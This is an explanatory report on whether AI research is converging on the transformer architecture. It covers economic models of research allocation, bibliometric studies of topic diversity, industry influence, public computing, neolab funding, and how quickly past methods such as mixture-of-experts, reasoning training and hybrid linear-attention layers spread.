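qH/2 ≥ pL

but this is best for society only if

(q − p)H ≥ pL

The first condition is easier to meet, so there is sometimes too much crowding and never too little. Patents don't help, because researchers in the model already get the full value of what they solve. In a larger version with many problems, the best allocation of researchers is worth up to about 20 per cent more than the competitive one. Hopenhayn and Squintani think this loss could be much greater when researchers can move on to new problems.

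Two researchers at competing laboratories may both work on the same problem and neglect another. A laboratory that employed both would put one on each problem. If crowding in AI works like this, merging laboratories would reduce it and splitting them up would make it worse.

Competition can also favour quick projects over valuable ones. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, found that firms race towards easy inventions but also choose some difficult ones because they can keep more of the benefit. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, let the number of firms vary. In their example, a vaccine is worth 10 and a drug for the same disease is worth 6, but whichever comes second loses half its value. The total is therefore 13 if the vaccine is invented first and 11 if the drug is.

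Suppose each firm working on the vaccine has a success rate of 0.1 a year, each firm working on the drug has a rate of 0.2, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. By their formulas, if there were only one or two firms, they would start with the vaccine. With three, each would gain by switching to the drug, even though starting with the vaccine would still be better for society. The more rivals a firm has, the less it can expect to earn from the second invention, so it cares more about being the first to make either one.

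Bryan and colleagues applied the model to the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic and estimated that 74 per cent more firms should have been working on vaccines. Most of that gap arose because a vaccine would have earned companies less than it was worth to society, but racing accounted for some of it.

*Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2011) gives a different explanation for the neglect of technologies that nobody can sell yet. In its simplest model, a scientist divides one unit of time between a technology in use now and one that may replace it later. Improving the current technology pays immediately, but improving the replacement pays only if the switch happens and nobody has improved the replacement further by then.

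Suppose the chance of a switch and the chance of being overtaken are both 50 per cent, each improvement raises quality by half, and the chance of success grows with the square root of the time spent. The scientist then spends about 4 per cent of the time on the later technology, while a planner who also counted the value of other people's follow-up work would want about 13 per cent. If someone else is certain to improve on the work, the scientist spends no time on the later technology.

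Acemoglu's partial remedy is to have researchers with different beliefs, skills or tastes, since adding more scientists who all want the same thing changes little. By this reasoning, fifty laboratories that all expected transformers to remain the best approach might explore no more widely than five, while one group that persisted with a different approach could make a real difference. A dominant laboratory that expected to make most of the later improvements itself would also have more reason to start early.

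### Klinger and colleagues' evidence

The best-known attempt to measure the variety of AI research is *A narrowing of AI research?* by Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022). They downloaded all 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, an online research archive. They counted as AI research the papers in four categories devoted to AI, about 89,000 in all, and papers from other categories that used the vocabulary of those four unusually often.

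An algorithm then sorted the words in the papers' abstracts into topics according to which words tended to appear together. It found 750 topics, of which Klinger and colleagues discarded 193 as too general or too hard to interpret. They measured the variety of what was left in three ways:

- **Balance** is how evenly papers are spread over topics. One version is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, with topics in place of firms.
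- **Weitzman diversity** adds up how different the topics are from one another, regardless of how many papers each has.
- **Rao-Stirling diversity** combines the two. It multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adds up the results.

When a field is split equally between two topics, its balance is the same however different the topics are, but its Rao-Stirling diversity is four times as high when the distance between them is 0.8 as when it is 0.2.

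Klinger and colleagues found that balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017, while Weitzman diversity mostly levelled off earlier. When they repeated the analysis with other ways of choosing papers and finding topics, they again found a rise followed by stagnation, and in some cases a decline. The study therefore shows that AI research stopped getting broader, but gives only weak evidence that it got narrower. It also can't show how large the changes were in practical terms, because the measures are scaled to their own past variation.

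Klinger and colleagues found a clearer difference between companies and other institutions. In repeated samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015, the papers with a company author were less varied on every version of every measure. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, recommendation systems and hardware for deep learning. Universities did relatively more work on health, ethics, law and older optimisation methods.

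The difference is much less certain for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues ran 18 regressions on 188 organisations for 2018 to 2020, controlling for the number of papers each had published. The estimated effect of being a company was negative in 15 but statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in only five. Nine of the regressions also included a separate term for each organisation, which should leave almost nothing for the company term to measure, since organisations rarely turn from universities into companies. In the other nine, the effect was significant in two. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, alongside Google and Microsoft.

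A more basic limit, for the question of paradigm change, is that research can cover many topics while using few methods. A university that applies a standard neural network to brain scans adds to the variety of topics without exploring an alternative to that network. Methods can also become more alike while topics stay different, as happened when transformers spread from language to computer vision.

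### What newer data show

The data in Klinger and colleagues' study end more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. Later studies mostly find that research has become more concentrated, but they differ on when this began.

Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted 494,311 papers from AI conferences and journals into 150 topics. Inequality between the topics fell until about 2012, then rose until the data ended in 2021. Klinger and colleagues, however, found that the balance between topics on arXiv was improving just after 2012. The difference may come from the sources, because Zhou and colleagues used established journals and conferences, while almost all AI papers on arXiv date from after 2012. Some of the apparent broadening on arXiv could therefore have come from new groups of researchers joining the site.

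The longest recent series covers all of computer science. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the vocabulary of pairs of papers overlapped. The overlap rose steadily in computer science from 2015 to 2025 but hardly changed in mathematics and physics. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the rise to the field's convergence on deep learning and generative AI.

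Some of the apparent narrowing may come from how people write papers. In biomedicine, much of a similar decline disappeared once researchers removed standard phrases about licences and authors' roles. They did not report the same correction for computer science, where papers have also become more uniform. The share of computer science papers that follow one common order of seven sections rose from 1 to 19 per cent over the decade.

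The convergence in computer science seems to have slowed slightly since 2021. This counts somewhat against the idea that the leading companies are driving the convergence, because their spending and their lead over universities grew enormously in those years.

At the main AI conferences, however, research on language models grew quickly. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted keywords in 80,814 papers from five conferences. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword about language models. In 2025, 3,720 did, or 19 per cent of that year's papers. At ACL, the main conference on language processing, the five largest topics took a growing share of papers, while older topics, such as identifying which sense of a word a writer means, levelled off or shrank.

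But the conferences were growing so fast that the number of papers without such a keyword also nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025, from about 8,400 to 16,000. Alternatives can therefore get more attention even as their share falls. New subjects also keep appearing, both within the dominant ones and alongside them. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which covers 22 conferences, found rapid growth in research on safety, reasoning with several kinds of data, and agents, while work on translation and graph-based methods levelled off.

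Few of these papers are about replacing the transformer. Khanbayov and Kurban found 42 papers with "state space model" as a keyword in 2025, about one paper in 470, up from 11 a year earlier. The count may omit papers that use narrower terms such as "Mamba". State-space models met all four of Khanbayov and Kurban's criteria for topics likely to grow rapidly. When they tested the criteria on 2022 data, 27 per cent of the selected topics at least tripled within three years, about twice the rate for all topics.

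### How a few companies could steer the field

Companies could affect what everyone else studies in at least four ways: by hiring researchers, having far more computing power, setting the tests that count and keeping their methods secret.

*Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), citing earlier work by Ahmed and others, reports that 70 per cent of new doctoral graduates in the field go straight into industry. That leaves fewer people to supervise students or pursue a line of research for ten years without a product. Researchers in industry can still explore if their employer allows it, as Google did with the transformer, but the employer decides how much exploring they do.

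At the efficiency assumed earlier, a university group with eight H100s would need about six weeks for a training run of 10^22 FLOP and more than eleven years for one of 10^24. OpenAI's research and development chips at the end of 2025 could do the larger run in about an hour. Universities can still invent an architecture, but they can't test whether it keeps its advantage in large models. A student who needs convincing results may sensibly choose to study or adapt a model a company has already trained.

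Shared benchmarks encourage convergence because an idea has to do well on the accepted tests to get attention. The share of computer science papers with an experiments section rose from 31 to 59 per cent between 2015 and 2025, according to Bekkerman and colleagues, so more researchers may be competing on measured results. But the tests don't always favour the incumbent architecture. MiniMax's first hybrid model did well on them despite its weakness in reasoning.

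Secrecy has more mixed effects. Because the leading developers publish little about their methods, outsiders tend to build on the last good published design, which is usually some form of transformer. But researchers who can't copy the leaders' latest methods also have more reason to develop their own.

Secrecy also weakens all the studies of published papers, because the papers would not show whether the leading laboratories had stopped exploring alternatives to the transformer. If the laboratories were testing ten alternatives and publishing none of them, AI research would look narrower than it is.

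### Do companies narrow research or follow what works?

Companies publish too few papers to narrow the field through their own output. In Klinger and colleagues' data, companies accounted for about a tenth of institutional contributions to AI research. The 15 most active companies contributed to nearly 60 per cent of AI papers in the mid-2000s, when there were few, but to about 25 per cent between 2015 and 2019 and just under 20 per cent in early 2020.

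Companies could more plausibly have narrowed AI research by influencing other researchers. Papers with a company author received an average of 26 citations, compared with 14 for other papers. Klinger and colleagues' estimates still imply about twice as many citations after adjusting for the year, the number of institutions and the topic. About 60 per cent of the companies' papers also had a university co-author, and *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that such partnerships had grown considerably since around 2010.

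However, citations can't show whether companies led other researchers or followed them. Companies may publish better work, or recruit people whose work would have been influential anyway. Klinger and colleagues say that their analysis is descriptive and does not establish that companies shape the field's direction. They suggest following researchers who move from universities to companies, or who start collaborating with companies, to see whether their research topics change. Such a study would still need a comparison with similar researchers who did neither, since the whole field was moving towards deep learning at the time.

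*Understanding Teams and Productivity in Information Retrieval Research (2000-2018)* (2024) found that university researchers in information retrieval, a field neighbouring AI, worked on more varied topics than companies did. Joint papers made the two groups' topics more alike in some cases and less alike in others.

Companies may research fewer subjects and still produce more of the ideas that change them. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 study of hundreds of thousands of AI conference papers and 173 notable models. The study found that papers by company teams were more likely to be highly cited and to be disruptive, which usually means that later researchers cite the paper instead of the work it built on.

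The order of events also suggests that companies were at least partly responding to deep learning's success. Neural networks began to outperform other methods in speech and image recognition around 2012, after university researchers had kept working on them for decades, and companies then invested heavily. The companies' money, software and citations probably made the convergence faster and more complete. But universities had strong reasons to take up deep learning anyway, and nobody has measured how much more varied AI research would be if the companies had been smaller or more numerous.

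### Would public computing power help?

One possible remedy that Klinger and colleagues mention is to give university researchers enough computing power to work independently of companies. Governments have begun to do so. In January 2024, the United States launched a pilot of its National AI Research Resource, which offers researchers computing time from public agencies and companies. Two of Europe's main public machines opened in 2025. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and JUPITER in Germany has about 24,000. Each chip is roughly as fast as an H100.

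Together, the European machines JUPITER and Isambard-AI have less than 2 per cent of the computing capacity that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. They could not support a frontier developer, but they are large enough for serious tests of new architectures. At the usual efficiency, all of JUPITER could finish a 10^24 FLOP run in about a day and a half, and all of Isambard-AI could finish it in six days. A 10^26 FLOP run would take JUPITER about four and a half months.

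Researchers in many other sciences also use these machines, so no single project is likely to have a whole machine to itself for months. How the operators divide the time therefore matters as much as the total. A thousand small grants of time would mostly support experiments that universities can already afford, while a few large ones could test promising designs at the scale where MiniMax found its hybrid's weaknesses. At the commercial price used earlier, $100 million would pay for about 28 runs of 10^24 FLOP each.

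Cheap computing power would not by itself make research more varied. In Bryan and colleagues' model, lowering the cost of entry brings in more firms, which gives them all more reason to race for quick results. Researchers with free computing time might likewise use it to publish another improvement to language models. Hopenhayn and Squintani's analysis supports subsidizing less fashionable lines of research. In AI, that would mean reserving some computing time for designs that differ substantially from the transformer.

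Someone would then have to choose the designs, and Klinger and colleagues point out that researchers know more about the quality of their own ideas than officials do. They add that governments competing to lead in AI are tempted to back whatever works best today. Funders could reduce the risk of choosing badly by paying for tests in stages and requiring recipients to publish their results, including failures.

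## How newcomers with other designs are funded, supplied and absorbed

Private investors already fund far more research outside the leading laboratories than public computing grants do. Much of their money goes to neolabs, heavily funded start-ups that put new AI research before products. Mint reported in January 2026 that there were probably dozens of them. Investors hope to find the next OpenAI, which also began as a research laboratory. Neolabs have no existing products to protect, so if the leaders neglect good alternative designs, neolabs should be among the first to develop them.

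### What the neolabs want to change

Many neolabs aren't trying to replace the current method. According to Mint, Reflection AI raised $2 billion to build an open model, Humans& raised $480 million for systems that help people collaborate, and Periodic Labs raised $300 million to automate scientific research. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion for AI that works through conversation and sight (Observer, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's A.I. Startup Hits $12B Valuation*, 2025). Noeri raised $110 million to adjust the instructions, tools and models a company uses for each task (Dina, *Stanford professors' AI lab Noeri launches with $110m, backed by Nvidia*, 2026). These companies could all succeed without showing whether anything works better than the transformer, so they don't count as alternatives here.

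Discovery Loop is harder to classify, because its AI agents might discover a new architecture or only refine the existing one. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, and three colleagues left Google in August 2026 to found the company, which announced a first funding round of $1.2 billion on 2 December. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) describes the company's plan to have the agents propose hypotheses, run experiments and learn from the results, starting with machine learning.

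The neolabs below either propose a more specific change or keep their method secret. The figures come from *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026), *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents* (Dotson, 2026), and Mint.

| Neolab | What it wants to change | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | Undisclosed | $3 billion in total by January 2026 |
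| Flapping Airplanes | The data and computation that training needs | $1 billion in October 2026, after $180 million in January |
| AMI Labs | What the model predicts | About $1 billion in March 2026 |
| Flourish | Energy use, with designs inspired by the brain | Reportedly seeking about $500 million in May 2026 |
| Inception | The order in which a model produces text | $50 million in November 2025 |
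| Subquadratic | Attention | $29 million in May 2026 |

Excluding Flourish, whose round may not have closed, these companies have raised about $5.3 billion. The six that don't count as clear alternatives raised about $6.1 billion in the rounds mentioned above. Neither list is complete, but total investment in neolabs clearly overstates how much goes into replacing the current method.

### How the alternatives would work

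Flapping Airplanes wants models to learn from much less data. Language models train on trillions of tokens, far more words than a person hears or reads in a lifetime, so there is probably room for improvement. Training a model of the same size on a tenth of the tokens would take about a tenth of the compute, unless the new method used more compute per token. The company is also writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips. That software could make transformers faster too, so part of the company's research would help the existing method.

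AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun chairs, is developing world models for uses such as robotics and transport. In the approach LeCun favours, a network called an encoder turns an observation x, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers s that describes the scene. Another network, the predictor, estimates how an action a would change that description:

s = encoder(x)
s′ = predictor(s, a)

The system plans by trying out actions in the predictor. The predictor would always be right if the encoder described every scene with the same numbers, so developers need a way to keep the descriptions informative during training. Either network could be a transformer, so a switch to world models would not necessarily end the use of transformers.

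Inception uses diffusion models, which are common in image generation, to produce text and code. A diffusion model starts with noise or blanks and fills in the whole passage over several rounds, instead of writing one token after another. This can be fast, because each round handles many tokens at once. Diffusion models can also use transformers internally.

Ilya Sutskever's SSI has not revealed its method.

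### Subquadratic's claims and the outside tests

Subquadratic has the least money of these companies and proposes one of the smallest changes, a new kind of sparse attention. Sparse attention needs a way to choose which tokens to compare. DeepSeek's indexer and MiniMax's selector both do this by scoring every pair of tokens. Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues calculate in *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report* that DeepSeek-V3.2's indexer does more work than the attention itself once a text exceeds about 52,000 tokens, and 16 times as much at a million tokens.

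Subquadratic claims that the computation in its selection step grows only in proportion to the text's length, but it has not published the mechanism. If the conjecture behind Keles and colleagues' proof is true, no such method can closely match full attention on every input. Subquadratic's method could still work well on the texts people use.

The company built SubQ 1.1 Small by replacing the attention in an existing open-weight model and training it on about a trillion more tokens, according to Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026). Cheap attention probably made this affordable. For a text of a million tokens, Ramirez and colleagues put the attention work in one layer at 252 × 10^15 FLOP with full attention and 3.9 × 10^15 with their version. Training roughly triples the work, and a trillion tokens make a million such texts. In a model with 50 layers, attention alone would need

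full: 252 × 10^15 × 3 × 1,000,000 × 50 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP
sparse: 3.9 × 10^15 × 3 × 1,000,000 × 50 ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

At $4.50 per H100e per hour and the usual efficiency, that is about $136 million for full attention and $2 million for sparse attention. A company with $29 million could afford only the sparse version. An efficient architecture can therefore cost less to test, at least on long texts. Ramirez and colleagues ran more than a hundred long-text experiments.

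Appen, a data company that also evaluates AI models, tested some of the claims. Clubic's *Une startup affirme avoir une IA plus rapide et moins chère* reports that Appen had the source code for the attention step and found it 56 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 on a million tokens. Appen tested the model's abilities only by sending it queries, without access to its weights or training data. The model found a single hidden fact every time in texts of up to two million tokens.

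Verdict's *Could Sparse Attention become the future of generative AI?* reports that Appen confirmed near-perfect retrieval at six and 12 million tokens, but Clubic reports that Appen tested nothing longer than two million. The company itself reports 98 per cent at six and 12 million tokens, or 49 out of 50 questions. With so few questions, the true rate could be as low as 89 per cent.

Finding one fact is also a fairly easy test. MiniMax's first hybrid was good at retrieval but weak at combining facts. According to SoylentNews (2026), when Subquadratic launched its first model in May, it advertised a score of 83 on MRCR v2, a harder retrieval test on which GPT-5.5 scored 74. Ramirez and colleagues later found that the versions of their model with the best MRCR scores were not consistently the best at working with code and contracts.

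Subquadratic's newest model, Savant, came out on 2 December and accepts up to four million tokens. The company compared it with smaller models from the leading developers in Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026). These are its own figures:

| | Savant | Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning across documents (AA-LCR) | 84.5 | 82.2 | 84.2 |
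| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 66.4 | 71.0 | 66.6 |
| Financial analysis (Fin-RATE) | 52.2 | 64.8 | 46.4 |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 92.4 | 95.6 | 90.5 |
| Price per million input tokens | $0.10 | $2.00 | $0.20 |

Subquadratic advertises Savant as 20 times cheaper than Sonnet, but OpenAI's Luna gets similar scores on most of these tests at only twice Savant's input price. Savant has a clearer advantage in the length of text it accepts, which is four times Luna's limit. Subquadratic says that Savant starts answering after 10.28 seconds when given a million tokens and after 45 seconds when given four million. This 4.4-fold increase is close to the fourfold increase expected from a linear method, but the company could also get this result by using more chips for longer texts.

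Appen's speed test shows that Subquadratic has built a working system, but not that it has matched full attention in general. Will Depue, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Clubic, said the public evidence did not yet justify that larger claim. There is even less to test at the better-funded neolabs. Flapping Airplanes has nothing on sale, and neither AMI Labs nor SSI seems to have released a system that outsiders could compare with the leading models.

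### What a billion dollars buys

A billion dollars would cover about a week of the $50 billion in computing that OpenAI plans for 2026, or two weeks of its research computing if OpenAI still uses half of its capacity for R&D. Ámbito's *Neolabs* cites a venture fund's September count of $11.6 billion raised by ten neolabs in their latest large rounds. That would cover about 12 weeks of OpenAI's total computing. OpenAI can also keep spending heavily while it loses money. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027.

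A neolab can still do a lot of research with a billion dollars. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* reports that in late November SpaceX cut its price for smaller customers to between $10 and $12 per Blackwell chip per hour. If each chip counts as 2.5 H100e, that is $4.00 to $4.80 per H100e, so $4.50 remains a reasonable price for a newcomer. If the neolab spends half of its billion on computing and the rest on staff and other costs, it could afford about 140 training runs of 10^24 FLOP, or one of 10^26. A run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $1.8 billion, more than its whole budget.

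A billion dollars is thus enough to test many designs at a scale where small-model results often stop holding, and to take one of them close to the frontier. If that last run disappointed, too little would be left to find out why, fix the problem and try again. With a method that needed only a tenth of the compute, a run of 10^25 FLOP, costing $36 million, would match a 10^26 FLOP run using existing methods. Lack of money should therefore hold back research on efficiency less than research on methods whose benefits appear only at great scale.

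### Suppliers that are also investors

Neolabs depend on the established industry for chips and money. Nvidia has invested in Flapping Airplanes and AMI Labs, and both Nvidia and AMD have invested in Thinking Machines. Some of that money is likely to return to the chipmakers when the neolabs buy or rent chips. Alphabet's venture arm, GV, also backed Flapping Airplanes. Alphabet itself has invested in Discovery Loop and is its cloud partner, according to Mint's *AI Startup Discovery Loop, founded by former Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean*. The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs* reported that Meta did not invest in AMI Labs but was expected to become a partner.

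These suppliers don't obviously want the transformer to survive. Nvidia benefits from any architecture that runs well on its chips, and new developers make it less dependent on a few large customers. A method that needed far fewer chips could reduce its sales, but a stake in the inventor would partly offset the loss. An architecture that needed a different kind of chip would threaten Nvidia more, but a neolab that takes Nvidia's money and writes software for its chips is unlikely to start with one.

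Newcomers have some choice of cloud provider. Subquadratic uses smaller cloud companies because, its co-founder Justin Dangel said, the hyperscalers are "very expensive". Chips have also become easier to rent since the spring. Anthropic reportedly decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips, and SpaceX was offering them for early 2027 at around $5 an hour each. A billion dollars would rent them all for five and a half months. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so the chips could perform 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, half of Grok 4's training run. Few start-ups could have found that much spare capacity when chips were scarcer.

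### How the leaders absorb newcomers

Ashu Garg, an investor at Foundation Capital, told Mint that most neolabs will end up with something only slightly better than the alternatives, and that such a small improvement won't matter. He may be right about their chances as independent businesses, but a small improvement could still be valuable to a leading developer. If OpenAI got 10 per cent more out of each chip, it would save about $4.5 billion a year, almost four times what Flapping Airplanes has raised. A leader and a neolab could therefore both gain from a sale, as in Salant's analysis of patents, and Flapping Airplanes plans to sell its technology to other companies.

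Sometimes a leading company buys a newcomer, as Google did with DeepMind in 2014. It can also just hire the newcomer's people. Thinking Machines lost one founder to Meta in October 2025 and two more to OpenAI in January 2026. The largest technology companies have offered individual researchers more than $300 million, according to Mint. Flapping Airplanes tries to avoid this competition by recruiting young people who would otherwise have started a PhD or gone into finance.

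A licensing deal can combine the two. The best-known example involves Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper. Huxiu's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026) traces his career. He joined Google in 2000, left in 2009 and returned in 2012. After the transformer, he worked on the chatbot Meena and predicted in an internal memo that such systems could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars. Google's executives declined to release Meena, citing safety and fairness. In 2021 Shazeer and his colleague Daniel De Freitas left to found Character.AI, which let users chat with invented characters and was worth $1 billion by March 2023.

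In August 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back both founders of Character.AI and some of their researchers. eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* reports that Google received a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology and that the company remained separate. Other developers could therefore still license the technology but could no longer hire the team that had built it. Shazeer became a co-leader of Google's Gemini models. On 18 June 2026 he announced his move to OpenAI, where he leads research on architecture.

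### Whether absorption removes rivals or spreads their ideas

Character.AI lost its founders to a much larger competitor, and Thinking Machines lost three of its founders within months. Each move can leave one fewer organisation able to pursue a different plan. The new employer decides whether the work continues, and if it drops a project, outsiders may never learn whether the idea failed or the company gave the chips to other projects.

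On the other hand, an idea may need a leading developer's resources to be developed further. Shazeer has said that in an ideal small experiment, a researcher has an idea in the morning, writes the code and sees results the same day. At the largest scale, he said, a developer gets one run and must work out from it which changes helped. Improvements that work separately may also fail together. A start-up that can pay for only one such run has little chance to learn from it. At OpenAI, Shazeer can test an architecture on far more chips than Character.AI could have afforded.

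Shazeer's career doesn't settle which effect is stronger, because Character.AI was a new kind of product, not a challenge to the transformer. Google's refusal to release Meena looks like a better example of a leader hesitating over a product that might hurt its main business, though the executives gave other reasons. None of the deals described here shows a leader buying a rival architecture and then either shelving it or making it work at scale. OpenAI's decision to put Shazeer in charge of architecture suggests that at least one leader is looking for improvements there, but it doesn't show how far from the transformer OpenAI is willing to go.

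People also leave the leading developers. Sutskever left OpenAI, LeCun left Meta, and Discovery Loop's four founders left Google, which suggests that researchers who disagree with a leader's priorities can find money elsewhere. Investors may even be more willing to back them because their companies could later be sold. But neolabs also draw people out of universities. Stefano Ermon, the Stanford professor who founded Inception, told Mint that he had not seen so much turnover in a decade of teaching, and that training the next generation might become harder. Some neolab research may therefore replace university work instead of adding to it.

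Absorbing newcomers can do less harm when there are several leading developers, because a researcher whose project one company rejects can go to a competitor. If one company employed everyone able to build frontier models, that researcher would have no comparable place to take the project. Google paid $2.7 billion for a deal centred on Shazeer and kept him for less than two years.

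## How quickly past changes reached the leading laboratories

Since 2017, AI developers have adopted or at least tried several new methods, and public papers and releases show roughly when. In the table, "large-scale use" means use in a model close in size to the largest of its time, and "leading developers" are those near the top in capability when the change happened.

| Method | First publication | First large-scale use | Use by most leading developers | Lag from publication |
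|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017, Google | 2018, OpenAI and Google | 2019 | 2 years |
| Mixture-of-experts | January 2017, Google | 2020, Google (in a transformer) | 2025 | 8 years |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | September 2024, OpenAI (without the method) | September 2024, OpenAI | February 2025 | 5 months |
| Hybrids with state-space or linear layers | December 2023, university researchers and a start-up | August 2024, AI21 Labs | Not known | 3 years so far |
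| Looped transformer | July 2018, mostly Google | September 2026, OpenAI (reported) | Not known | 8 years so far |
| Text diffusion | 2021, Google | None known | Not known | 5 years so far |

### The transformer and Google's late chatbot

Google's researchers first used the transformer for translation. A year later OpenAI used it to build GPT, a model trained to predict the next word. In October 2018 Google released BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. BERT improved scores on eleven language benchmarks, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026). Facebook had trained a stronger version by July 2019. So the leading developers replaced one architecture family with another in about two years, and Google, which invented the transformer, was among the first to use it.

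Google also put BERT into its search engine in 2019, but it was slow to release a chatbot. It announced Meena in January 2020 without releasing it, and opened Bard to the public only in March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Because Google delayed a product rather than the use of a new architecture, its experience is poor evidence that leading laboratories are slow to adopt architectures.

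### Mixture-of-experts took eight years

An ordinary transformer layer applies attention and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately with the same weights. A mixture-of-experts model has many such networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, according to *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025). By the usual formula for training compute, it needs about an eighteenth as much compute per token as an ordinary network of that size.

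Google's 2017 paper applied the mixture-of-experts method to recurrent networks, and in 2020 Google trained a transformer version with 600 billion parameters. Other developers followed slowly. Mistral released its mixture-of-experts model, Mixtral, in December 2023. A year later DeepSeek-V3, which also used the method, scored 94.1 on a combined index by SemiAnalysis, against 95.5 for GPT-4o. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B still used every parameter for every token in July 2024, and Meta adopted the method only with Llama 4 in April 2025. By early 2026 the method was standard in large open-weight models. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) compared ten releases from January and February, and the only two without experts had little more than three billion parameters.

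The leaders may have switched earlier than this. GPT-4 reportedly used experts in 2023, but OpenAI never confirmed it.

Part of the delay was probably due to engineering. The chips must hold all the experts, including those a token doesn't use, and send tokens to one another. If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, some chips are overloaded while the rest wait. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) still describes routing as a major challenge in a model that uses 16 of 896 experts, and Moonshot had to develop a new load-balancing method. The savings also matter more in larger models and with more users to serve, so laboratories had less reason to do this engineering in 2018 than in 2024.

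### Reasoning spread in five months

In reasoning training, a model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, and an algorithm makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Raschka's example is to find two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. The model tries 5 and 5, calculates that their product is 25, and moves on to 3 and 7. Training makes this kind of checking more common because attempts that include it succeed more often.

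OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Google had an experimental reasoning model by December. DeepSeek released R1, with its weights and a description of its training, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. Anthropic and xAI followed in February. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around the release of R1.

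Conditions strongly favored quick adoption because developers could add this training to models they already had, using the same chips, and the gains on mathematics and code were large and easy to measure.

The five months exclude the time when only OpenAI knew about the method. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that OpenAI saw its first convincing results in mid-2023, so it had the method for more than a year before releasing a product. Its secrecy probably delayed everyone else, though OpenAI itself was not reluctant to change method. A smaller developer that made the same discovery would have had as much reason to keep it secret.

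### How the new hybrid models work

Hybrid models have spread more slowly. Many of the recent ones use a linear layer called Gated DeltaNet, or a close relative. It keeps a table of numbers, S, and updates it with each token's key k and value v. In the version that Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, used, with b written for their 2β, the update is

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − bₜkₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ

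The number α, between 0 and 1, makes old content fade. I is the identity matrix, which on its own would leave the table unchanged, and b controls how much the layer removes of what it had stored under the same key. Keys have length 1, so looking up the new key in the updated table gives

Sₜkₜ = αₜ(1 − bₜ)Sₜ₋₁kₜ + vₜ

If b is 1, the new value replaces the old one completely. If b is greater than 1, the old value changes sign, which helps the layer track something that switches back and forth. Alibaba and Moonshot use versions where b can't exceed 1.

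Because the table's size is fixed, it takes up only about 1 megabyte per layer at 32,000 tokens, compared with 128 megabytes for a common form of full attention. But *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that each of Kimi K3's tables has room for only 128 fully separate keys, and that beyond this some values get mixed up with others.

### Gains and losses against attention

The most carefully controlled public comparison comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. Merrill and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens, keeping the data and training recipe close to those of the earlier Olmo 3. The new model matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer tokens, and its loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer. At the price used earlier, a training run of this size costs about $900,000.

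Three-quarters of Olmo 3's layers attend only to nearby tokens, so it isn't a pure full-attention model. Merrill and colleagues replaced those layers. In smaller experiments, they did compare hybrids with ordinary full attention, and the hybrid with Gated DeltaNet was better at all seven sizes, up to a billion parameters.

The results on long texts depended partly on how the team adapted each finished model to them:

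| Text length in tokens | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid, same adaptation | Olmo Hybrid, newer adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 95.8 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| 64,000 | 70.9 | 76.9 | 85.0 |

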